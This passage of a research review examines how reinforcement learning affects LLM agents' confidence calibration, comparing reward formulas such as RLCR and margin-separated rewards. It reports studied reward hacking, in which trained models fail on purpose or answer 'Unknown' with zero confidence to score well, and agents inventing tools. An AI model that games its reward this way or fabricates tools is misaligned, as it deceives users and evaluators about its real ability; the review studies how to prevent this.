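| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The trained agent was better at using tools, and its score on the basic multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 13.6 to 23.5. But when it lacked the right tool, it almost always invented or misused one. Its general ability to follow instructions changed little, and its score on a standard test fell from 62.4 to 59.8.

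Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is more closely associated with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is useful because the two runs used the same data, reward function and settings. But the agent without reasoning also learned much less, as its lower reward shows. Comparing the agents at equal rewards would show whether reasoning itself contributes to the increase or only helps the agent learn the same habit faster.

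Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools, also increased tool hallucination. Yin and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after this training, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The score stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. Training on mathematics therefore changed how the model processes tool requests, but the comparison doesn't show that this change caused the hallucinations.

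The hallucinations were hard to remove afterward. Telling the agent not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the hallucination rate when it had no tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and made-up responses lowered that rate to 55.8%, but the SynTool reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Zhou and colleagues' training had the opposite effect, nearly eliminating their agent's tool calls when no tools were available. Their reward also gives credit for asking questions and admitting inability, while SynTool's gives credit for successful tool use. The contrast suggests that the tasks and the reward determine which habit the agent learns, though the GSM8K result shows that the problem can appear without tool tasks.

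Neither hallucination rate measures confidence. An agent that invents a tool in 90% of cases might still give those calls lower probabilities than its justified calls, and its confidence separation would then be intact.

### Evidence that reasoning improves confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about reasoning in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten ranges. The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

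GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, had an AUROC of 0.777 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 0.675 for the non-reasoning GLM-4. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 still had the better AUROC (0.721 compared with 0.643) even though it was less accurate (57% compared with 64%), so its better confidence separation was not just a result of higher accuracy.

The count of 33 may be wrong, because the published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, are identical to three decimal places on every dataset. One set is probably a copying error, which would make 6 of the 36 comparisons unreliable. The results for the other four models still support the overall pattern.

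These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a reward, because the models in each pair can differ in their training data and methods as well as in how they reason. One of the six, R1-Distill-Qwen, learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The results show that a model trained to reason can give good confidence estimates, but not that outcome rewards produce them.

Slow, exploratory reasoning can also improve confidence estimates without any training. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of it in GLM-4's prompt, the model's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. When they removed the explored alternatives and changes of direction from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734 and its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161.

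An outcome reward may therefore teach the model to consider alternatives, which helps it notice when an answer is doubtful, but it may also make the model more certain of whatever it writes. Which effect is stronger may depend on the model's size, since Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with scale. The experiments that followed a model through training used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger systems.

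### The results side by side

The first column of numbers describes the model before training, except in the last row, which compares two finished models. For *The Confidence Dichotomy*, the column describes the model without a tool.

| Source | Model and task | Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, tool decisions | Overlap of perplexities | 34.50% | 70.21% | Separation probably worse |
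| *The Confidence Dichotomy* | Qwen2.5 3B, search on NQ | Stated confidence when wrong | 0.879 | 0.948 | More overconfident |
| *The Confidence Dichotomy* | Qwen2.5 3B, code on AIME 2024 | Stated confidence when wrong | 0.968 | 0.868 | Less overconfident |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | ECE, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 | Calibration better |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | AUROC, token probabilities | 0.776 | 0.749 | Separation slightly worse |
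| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 | Separation worse |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | AUROC, average of three tests | 0.698 | 0.767 | Separation better |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AIME 2025 | AUROC within questions | Higher, value not stated | 0.54 | Separation worse |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B to 8B, decisions | ECE, average | 0.182 | 0.133 | Calibration better |
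| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, no tools available | Tool hallucination | 34.8% | 90.2% | Behavior worse, confidence not measured |
| Yoon and colleagues | GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 32B, TriviaQA | AUROC, stated confidence | 0.675 | 0.777 | Separation better in the reasoning model |

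## Rewarding honest stated confidence

A right-or-wrong reward ignores the confidence an agent states, so the most direct remedy for overconfidence is to make part of the reward depend on that confidence. The formula must give the agent the most reward when it states its real chance of being right, and must never let it gain by answering badly on purpose.

### Why the Brier penalty favors honesty

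The Brier score charges the squared distance between confidence and result. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the agent states a confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the stated confidence c, and (c − p)² is smallest when c = p. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when the agent states its actual probability of being correct. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

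Some penalties look reasonable but are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence c and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), its average is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, where p is the chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, an honest confidence of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.42, while a confidence of 1 has an average penalty of only 0.30. Training on that penalty would teach the agent to exaggerate.

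The Brier penalty also rewards confidence separation. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% of the time on the other half. If it states 60% throughout, it is perfectly calibrated and its average penalty is 0.24 per question. If it can tell the two halves apart and states 90% and 30%, its average penalty falls to 0.15.

### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

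y − (c − y)²

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.51 at 30%. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% and 0.09 at 30%. Subtracting the average penalty from p gives an average reward of

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

An honest agent therefore earns p². Since p² rises with p, the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the actual probability that it is right.

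For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so low confidence was often warranted. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which avoids the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found.

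The table shows results on HotpotQA and average results across six unfamiliar question sets. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
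| Outcome reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Outcome reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Outcome reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. It separated right from wrong answers there no better than the outcome-trained model's token probabilities did. On unfamiliar questions, it separated them better than any alternative, though its ECE of 0.21 was still large.

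The gain in separation was smaller for other models. On HotpotQA, RLCR's AUROC was 0.58 for both OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 after training on the outcome reward. On mathematics problems, the Qwen2.5 model's AUROC was 0.67 with RLCR and 0.47 with the outcome reward, but the separate classifier reached 0.78. RLCR matched the classifier only after a warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. After the warm-up, however, the model sometimes found the right answer to questions unrelated to mathematics and then wrote a stray number in its place.

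RLCR changes both the reward and the instructions, which ask the model to analyze its doubts, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the outcome-trained model the same instructions, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model's responses raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the responses by more than half.

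They also tried adding calibration to the outcome-trained model, applying the Brier penalty only to the analysis and the confidence, not the answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model's stated confidence roughly matched its overall accuracy but barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

### When a deliberate wrong answer pays

An agent can always avoid the Brier penalty by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. Under RLCR this earns 0, and an honest attempt earns p², which is never less. The balance is delicate, however. If the penalty counts double, an honest attempt earns

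p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5. If the agent would get a question right 30% of the time, it earns −0.12 on average by making an honest effort and 0 by failing deliberately.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this behavior confidence reward hacking. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under four formulas. Where this average is negative, deliberate failure yields a higher reward. The log penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the stated confidence gave to the actual result.

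| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | RLCR | Correctness minus double Brier penalty | Correctness minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the Brier penalty alone, an agent gets a higher expected reward from failing on purpose than from an honest attempt, unless it is certain to succeed. With the log penalty, failing on purpose has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is below about 65%.

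Under the doubled Brier penalty, the average reward for honest confidence is lowest at p = 0.25 and rises from there, so an agent that is right 40% of the time still gains from becoming slightly more accurate. That does little to stop GRPO from teaching the agent to abstain. If one attempt in the group says "Unknown" with zero confidence, it gets 0 while the honest attempts average −0.08, so training reinforces that answer.

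Damani and colleagues produced the collapse in a small artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a random source with five possible results and had to predict the next draw, or write −1 to abstain. Its chance of being right was usually low. When trained on correctness minus the log penalty, it wrote −1 with zero confidence almost every time. It got nothing right but had a perfect calibration score. When trained with RLCR, it was right 34% of the time. The log penalty did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

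### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Both must be smooth functions. The average reward is p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c). For honesty to be the best policy, this must peak at c = p, so its slope there must be zero. The theorem says that a reward is safe exactly when it meets three conditions:

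- c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0 for every c between 0 and 1.
- As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- As c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, or f(0) ≥ g(0).

Comparing the rewards for right and wrong answers at a single point is enough to show that a better chance of being right never lowers an honest agent's expected reward. That reward is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Its slope in p is f(p) − g(p), because the remaining terms cancel by the equation in the list. If f starts no lower than g, and f can only rise while g can only fall, the slope is never negative.

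RLCR only just passes, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. The doubled penalty fails, with f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0. The plain right-or-wrong reward also passes because it never rewards failure, but it stays the same whatever confidence the agent states. Stating an honest confidence is the only best choice if f rises and g falls at every confidence.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the wrong-answer penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Apart from added constants, every safe reward is a weighted sum of those penalties over many confidence thresholds. For RLCR, the weight on threshold t is 2(1 − t).

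The theorem assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, and it describes only the behavior that earns the most reward, which training may not produce.

### Training under safe and unsafe rewards

Tan and colleagues tested the theory mainly on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model, again without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. One of their four datasets was a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed from each question. They called a question easy if both relevant passages remained, medium if one was missing and hard if both were missing. DeepMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy after training on each dataset.

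| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 40.6% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Figures below 0.1% appear as zero. Used alone, the calibration penalties severely reduced accuracy on every dataset. With the doubled Brier penalty on HotpotQA, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, compared with the right-or-wrong reward. The theory predicts this larger loss on harder questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

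The theory shows that an unsafe reward has a loophole, but training does not always lead a model to exploit it. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, and on the ordinary HotpotQA, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy by less than one point. A log penalty scaled down to about a fifth did no visible damage anywhere. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 79% on DeepMath with the full log penalty, which had reduced the Qwen2.5 model to zero, though formatting failures make the Qwen3 run hard to compare with others.

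Reward hacking also produces excellent scores on confidence metrics. On the modified HotpotQA, the model trained with the log penalty was right only 9.5% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.97 and its ECE was 0.02. Deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence are easy to recognize, so neither metric means much unless accuracy is reported with it.

The same experiments provide new evidence on whether an outcome reward erodes separation. The model stated its confidence under every reward, including the right-or-wrong reward, which did not depend on it. In the table, "Before" refers to the model after a short supervised warm-up that taught it the format. Excess confidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

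| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC, right or wrong only | AUROC, RLCR | Excess confidence, right or wrong only | Excess confidence, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 31.7 | 2.4 |
| DeepMath | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 56.8 | −0.8 |
| HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 33.5 | 12.3 |
| HotpotQA, modified | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 54.7 | 6.1 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered AUROC on all four datasets, to barely better than guessing. It also left the model more overconfident than any of the seven other safe rewards that Tan and colleagues tried. RLCR raised AUROC on three datasets. On the ordinary HotpotQA, AUROC still fell with RLCR, but by less than with the right-or-wrong reward.

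The pattern was less clear in Qwen3 4B. After training on the right-or-wrong reward, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.74 on the modified HotpotQA but rose from 0.68 to 0.72 on DeepMath. All these figures compare answers to different questions, so part of any separation comes from recognizing hard questions.

### A reward with a margin for search agents

None of those models had to use a tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy*, whose pilot study found that search agents become more confident in their mistakes, also trained search agents with a reward that took their stated confidence into account. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, trained on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and stated a confidence with each final answer.

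The paper objects to one feature of RLCR. A right answer with zero confidence and a wrong answer with zero confidence both earn 0, so the reward ranges for right and wrong answers touch. Its alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward, pays

- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) for a right answer
- −β₂c² for a wrong one

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the confidence.

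Whether this reward is proper depends on the weights. The average reward is

p[1 + β₁(2c − c²)] − (1 − p)β₂c²

Its slope in c is 2β₁p(1 − c) − 2β₂(1 − p)c. Setting the slope to zero gives the confidence that earns the most:

c / (1 − c) = (β₁ / β₂) × p / (1 − p)

The best confidence to state equals p for every p only if β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, an agent with an even chance of being right should state 67%, and if β₂ is twice β₁, it should state 33%. Unequal weights multiply the true odds by a constant, which shifts stated confidences in the same direction but keeps their order, so they would damage calibration and leave separation intact.

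With equal weights β, the margin-separated reward is also less novel than it looks. It equals 1 + β times the simpler reward

y − λ(c − y)², where λ = β / (1 + β)

This is RLCR with a smaller penalty. The paper also tests that simpler reward, with λ = 1/3, which corresponds to β = 1/2. The preprint doesn't give the values of β₁ and β₂, so it is unclear how much the two rewards differed.

The table compares the outcome reward, RLCR and the margin-separated reward for three instruct models. SimpleQA-verified contains 1,000 factual questions not used in training. In the last two columns, each arrow goes from the result with the outcome reward to the result with the margin-separated reward.

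| Model | Questions | Accuracy, outcome | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, margin | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | NQ | 43.1% | 22.3% | 45.5% | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.600 → 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HotpotQA | 27.4% | 24.3% | 29.2% | 0.699 → 0.286 | 0.599 → 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SimpleQA-verified | 34.8% | 21.2% | 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NQ | 61.1% | 65.2% | 69.3% | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.563 → 0.637 |
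| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 54.8% | 48.7% | 56.8% | 0.424 → 0.326 | 0.551 → 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SimpleQA-verified | 40.7% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3 4B | NQ | 45.7% | 28.5% | 45.5% | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.634 → 0.724 |
| Qwen3 4B | HotpotQA | 46.6% | 36.6% | 45.9% | 0.408 → 0.269 | 0.671 → 0.740 |
| Qwen3 4B | SimpleQA-verified | 42.2% | 33.1% | 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

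The margin-separated reward improved calibration and separation in all nine cases, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. AUROC rose by between 0.055 and 0.099, and this gain matters most here because rescaling cannot produce it. The paper's rescaling baseline is weak because it uses a fixed temperature of 1.5 for every model. A temperature fitted to each model would probably have closed much more of the gap in ECE.

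RLCR with λ = 1/3 came close to these results. On NQ, the 3B agent reached 44.5% accuracy with an AUROC of 0.677.

The margin-separated reward also helped an agent that solved mathematics problems with a code interpreter, though only modestly on hard ones. On AIME 2024, ECE fell from 0.692 to 0.573 and AUROC rose from 0.489 to 0.548.

### Confidences at the ends of the scale

In several of these runs, ECE and the Brier score are equal. For the 3B agent trained with RLCR, both are 0.091 on NQ, 0.148 on HotpotQA and 0.027 on SimpleQA-verified.

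The Brier score and ECE are equal when every stated confidence is 0 or 1. Each answer's squared error is then 0 or 1, so the Brier score is the share of answers whose stated confidence was wrong. ECE puts the zeros in one bin and the ones in another. The weighted gap in the lower bin is the share of all answers that were right with confidence 0, the weighted gap in the upper bin is the share that were wrong with confidence 1, and the two add up to the Brier score. Agreement to three decimals on three datasets doesn't prove that the confidences are all 0 or 1, but it would be a strange coincidence otherwise.

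All the scores on NQ fit a simple pattern in which 22.3% of the answers are right with confidence 1, 9.1% are wrong with confidence 1, and the remaining 68.6% are wrong with confidence 0. ECE and the Brier score would then both be 0.091. Of the wrong answers, 11.7% would tie with the right ones in confidence and the rest would rank below them, so the AUROC would be 1 − 0.117 / 2 = 0.941, which is the published value. The same pattern gives AUROCs of 0.902 on HotpotQA and 0.983 on SimpleQA-verified, which also match the published values.

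If this reconstruction is right, the agent reported near-zero confidence on about two thirds of the NQ questions and got almost none of them right. On the rest, it claimed certainty and was right 71% of the time. Its low ECE would then come mostly from the near-zero-confidence answers. The reconstruction is inferred from published averages, not from the agent's individual responses.

### Why RLCR cost the search agent so much

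RLCR cut the 3B search agent's accuracy on NQ from 43.1% to 22.3%. Tan and colleagues trained the same 3B model with the same formula and lost less than two points of accuracy on each of their four datasets. Damani and colleagues lost about one point with a 7B model.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* describes the drop as reward hacking, but the theorem shows that an agent can't increase its RLCR reward by failing, and the published NQ results are consistent with this. The average RLCR reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score, so the agent earned 0.223 − 0.091 = 0.132. It would have earned 0.186 by answering as accurately as the outcome-trained agent and stating 43% confidence every time. Training seems to have led the agent to a policy that scores poorly on its own training reward. Three differences between the experiments could explain this, but none of the papers tests them against one another.

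Under RLCR, an agent that states near-zero confidence gains little from becoming more accurate. The average reward is 2pc − c², where p is the chance of being right and c is the stated confidence, so one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.018 at 90% confidence, 0.001 at 5% and nothing at 0. On hard questions, an overconfident agent gains far more by lowering its confidence. If it is right 10% of the time and states 95%, it earns −0.71 on average. Stating 0 raises this to 0, and stating an honest 10% would add only another 0.01. Once every attempt at a question states 0, they all earn 0 whether right or wrong, which gives GRPO no training signal.

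The other search runs support this explanation. Accuracy held up both with λ = 1/3, where a right answer still earns 0.67 at zero confidence, and with the margin-separated reward, where it earns 1.

Some of Tan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On questions with both relevant passages removed, Qwen3 4B abstained 27% of the time before training, 25% after RLCR and only 6% after training on the right-or-wrong reward, according to a judge model. They also tested a safe reward that gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. When c is near zero, its incentive to be right is only half as strong as RLCR's. The 3B model scored 26% on DeepMath with this reward, compared with 41% with RLCR.

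But flatness can't be the whole explanation. The same 3B model started at only 16% on DeepMath, and RLCR still raised it to 41%. With a search tool, the untrained model started higher, at 34% on NQ, but training with RLCR lowered its score.

Damani et al. and Tan et al. both removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. The preprint of *The Confidence Dichotomy* mentions GRPO but doesn't specify whether its agents were trained with this division. If they were, the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found would push the agents' confidences toward the extremes.

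Suppose all the attempts in a group give the same answer, which has a 30% chance of being right. Half state 0% confidence and half state an honest 30%. The honest attempts get a higher reward on average, but the attempts that state 0% get the higher reward 70% of the time, so GRPO would reinforce stating 0%. Confidence would fall to zero on every question with a success rate below one half, and the flat incentive would then keep the agent from improving.

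The division would also explain why the 3B agent trained with the margin-separated reward has identical values too, with ECE and the Brier score both at 0.303 on NQ. The flat incentive can't explain this, because that reward has no flat region near zero, so something else must have driven those confidences to the extremes. A β₁ much larger than β₂ could have pushed them toward 1, but not toward 0.

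The models in the other two studies read any passages in the prompt and answered at once, whereas the search agents had to choose their queries over several turns. One reward covered the whole episode, so a mistake in either searching or judging confidence could lower the reward for both. The search agents' answers also had to match the reference exactly during training, while Tan and colleagues accepted HotpotQA answers that shared most of their words with the reference. A stricter checker lowers the success rate and moves more questions into the flat region.

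The task can't be the only cause, because the search agent kept its accuracy when only the weight of the penalty changed. Training it with RLCR, both with and without the division, would show how much the normalization contributes. Until someone runs that comparison, a penalty weight below 1 is an easy precaution for search agents. It keeps the reward proper, and a correct answer still earns a positive reward when the agent states zero confidence.

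## Rewarding forecasts of whether the episode will succeed

Rewards for honest confidence work when a checker can mark the final answer right or wrong. An agent in the middle of a long task usually has no such label for its latest step. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from web browsing. An agent that clicks the wrong button can go back, so the mistake may not matter. An agent may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment, so a step that seems to lead away from the goal can be necessary. Long tasks also tend to have several routes to success, so more than one action may be right at a given point.

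Xi and colleagues therefore judge a step partly by the episode's chance of success after it. Hathidara trains the agent to state that chance. After choosing each action, the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the whole episode is to succeed, and training compares each number with the final result.

Agents forecast their own success poorly without such training. Some of the agents tested in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77%. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found widespread overconfidence in eight multimodal models that carried out simulated household tasks.

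### Paying for success and grading the forecast

Hathidara's method uses the outcome of an episode twice. Let Yᵢ be 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Ȳ be the share of successes among the attempts at one task. In live training, step t of attempt i gets the advantage

(Yᵢ − Ȳ) + (rᵢₜ − r̄)

where rᵢₜ is the reward for that step and r̄ is the group's mean step reward. The first bracket pays for success. The second grades the forecast, using the reward

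r = w₁ × [1 − (c − Y)²] + w₂ × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2e

where c is the stated confidence and e is 1 if the agent wrote it in the required format. The main live run used w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.1.

The first term of r is a Brier reward, so its expected value is highest when c equals the probability of success. A weight of 1 is the largest for which Tan and colleagues' conditions guarantee that the agent can't gain by failing on purpose. The advantage also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which avoids the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found.

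If all six attempts at a task fail, the first bracket is zero for every attempt, and a plain outcome reward would give the agent no training signal. But a step where the agent states 10% confidence gets a Brier reward of 0.99, while one where it states 90% gets 0.19. Training therefore lowers the agent's confidence on that task, starting from the first step.

The term 4c(1 − c) keeps confidence away from 0 and 1. It is largest at 50% and zero at both ends of the scale. It also changes which forecast earns the most. If the chance of success is p, the best confidence to state is

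c = (p + 2w₂) / (1 + 4w₂)

when w₁ = 1. With w₂ = 0.1, an agent that is certain to fail should state 14%, and one that is certain to succeed should state 86%. The combined reward is therefore not proper, but the shift preserves the order of the forecasts, so rescaling could undo it. Hathidara also tried a dispersion term, which instead rewards confidence for being far from the group's average.

Without the reward for success, the agent could again gain by failing on purpose. But grading the forecast alone is enough when the agent can't influence the outcome. In *AlphaBet* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search the news and forecast real events. They scored the forecasts it made on several dates against the same eventual result. On 230 later events, its Brier score for questions with several options fell from 0.731 to 0.626, compared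 with 0.668 when it trained on only one date per event.

### Training on recorded episodes

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recordings of its own earlier attempts. The tasks came from ALFWorld, from text adventures in TextWorld, and from WebShop, a simulated online store. For each recorded step, the model wrote eight new versions of the action and the confidence. The reward was

0.5a + 0.2e + 0.3 × [1 − (c − Y)²]

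where a is 1 if the action matches the recorded one. All eight versions share the recorded outcome, so here the outcome serves only as a label. The model earns as much for copying an action from a failed episode as for copying one from a successful episode.

The table gives the pooled AUROC of stated confidence against the episode's outcome. The third column of numbers is for a predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's text. The last column is for the trained confidence after removing the part that those two can predict.

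| Tasks | Before | After | Step and length alone | After, step and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.689 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Confidence became a better predictor of success on all three sets of tasks, and not only because it tracked the step number. But on ALFWorld and TextWorld, the step number and text length still predicted success better than confidence did. The WebShop result is the most striking, but it is based on only 18 to 23 successful steps.

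Part of the improvement comes from learning to write a number at all. The evaluation counts a missing number as 50%, which creates ties and pulls AUROC toward 0.5. On only the steps where it wrote a number, the untrained model already had an AUROC of 0.610 on ALFWorld and 0.619 on TextWorld.

### Six reward formulas and three estimators

Hathidara compared six ways of grading the forecast on WebShop. AUROC ranged from 0.820 to 0.882, with overlapping intervals. It was 0.864 with the Brier reward and 0.839 with a reward based on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. Without any calibration term, AUROC was 0.559.

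The absolute difference did surprisingly well for a formula that gives the agent an incentive to exaggerate its forecasts. But exaggeration doesn't change AUROC if the forecasts stay in the same order. So the comparison shows that the six formulas are nearly equivalent for confidence separation, but they may still differ in calibration.

How the advantage was computed mattered much more. With the same reward, GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs, while RLOO reached 0.801 and 0.876. PPO stayed at 0.500 because it never learned to write its confidence in a readable format.

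The gap between GRPO and RLOO is hard to explain unless this version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation. For G attempts with rewards Rᵢ and mean reward R̄, RLOO's advantage is

Rᵢ − (mean of the other rewards) = G / (G − 1) × (Rᵢ − R̄)

With eight attempts, this is only 8/7 times GRPO's advantage without the division. The paper doesn't test whether the division caused the gap, and other evidence suggests that its effect on separation is smaller. The division lowered AUROC only slightly in Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment, and Ye and colleagues found that it harmed calibration but had little effect on separation.

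### Training in the live environment

In the live experiments, the agent made its own attempts at ALFWorld tasks over 120 rounds, with six attempts at each of four tasks per round. Hathidara trained four versions with a calibration reward and a control with only the outcome and format rewards. The "balanced" versions give successes and failures equal total weight within a group. The table shows results on 128 new tasks. "Early" means the first three steps, and brackets give 95% intervals.

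| Training | Episodes that succeed | ECE, all steps | Early AUROC | Change in early AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.689 | – |
| Outcome and format only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.708 | +0.019 [−0.010, 0.051] |
| Brier, spread term | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.761 | +0.072 [0.026, 0.112] |
| Balanced Brier, spread term | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.765 | +0.076 [0.038, 0.111] |
| Brier, dispersion term | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.790 | +0.101 [0.069, 0.134] |
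| Balanced Brier, dispersion term | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.737 | +0.048 [0.002, 0.086] |

All four calibration rewards improved early AUROC and greatly reduced ECE, while the success rate stayed about the same. Of the most confident tenth of early steps, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training, compared with 56% to 66% afterward. Each version was trained only once, so the differences between the four may be due to chance.

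Much of the improvement in ECE came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts before training. Mean confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

An agent that always stated the average success rate would have an ECE of zero and would match the trained agents' Brier scores over all steps. Across the runs, 4.6% to 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts, so a constant forecast would score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. The agents showed some skill in the first three steps. A constant forecast would score between 0.151 and 0.162 on those steps, while three of the four agents scored 0.137 to 0.140 and the fourth scored 0.157.

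Hathidara also trained the 14-billion-parameter version of the model. Its pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the interval for the change includes zero.

### Better at ranking tasks, not attempts

The gain in early AUROC came mostly from ranking tasks against each other. Between-task AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, but only the increase for the Brier reward with the dispersion term was statistically significant. Within-task AUROC, which compares attempts at the same task, did not clearly change. Hathidara had chosen early within-task AUROC in advance as the test of success, and none of the four versions passed.

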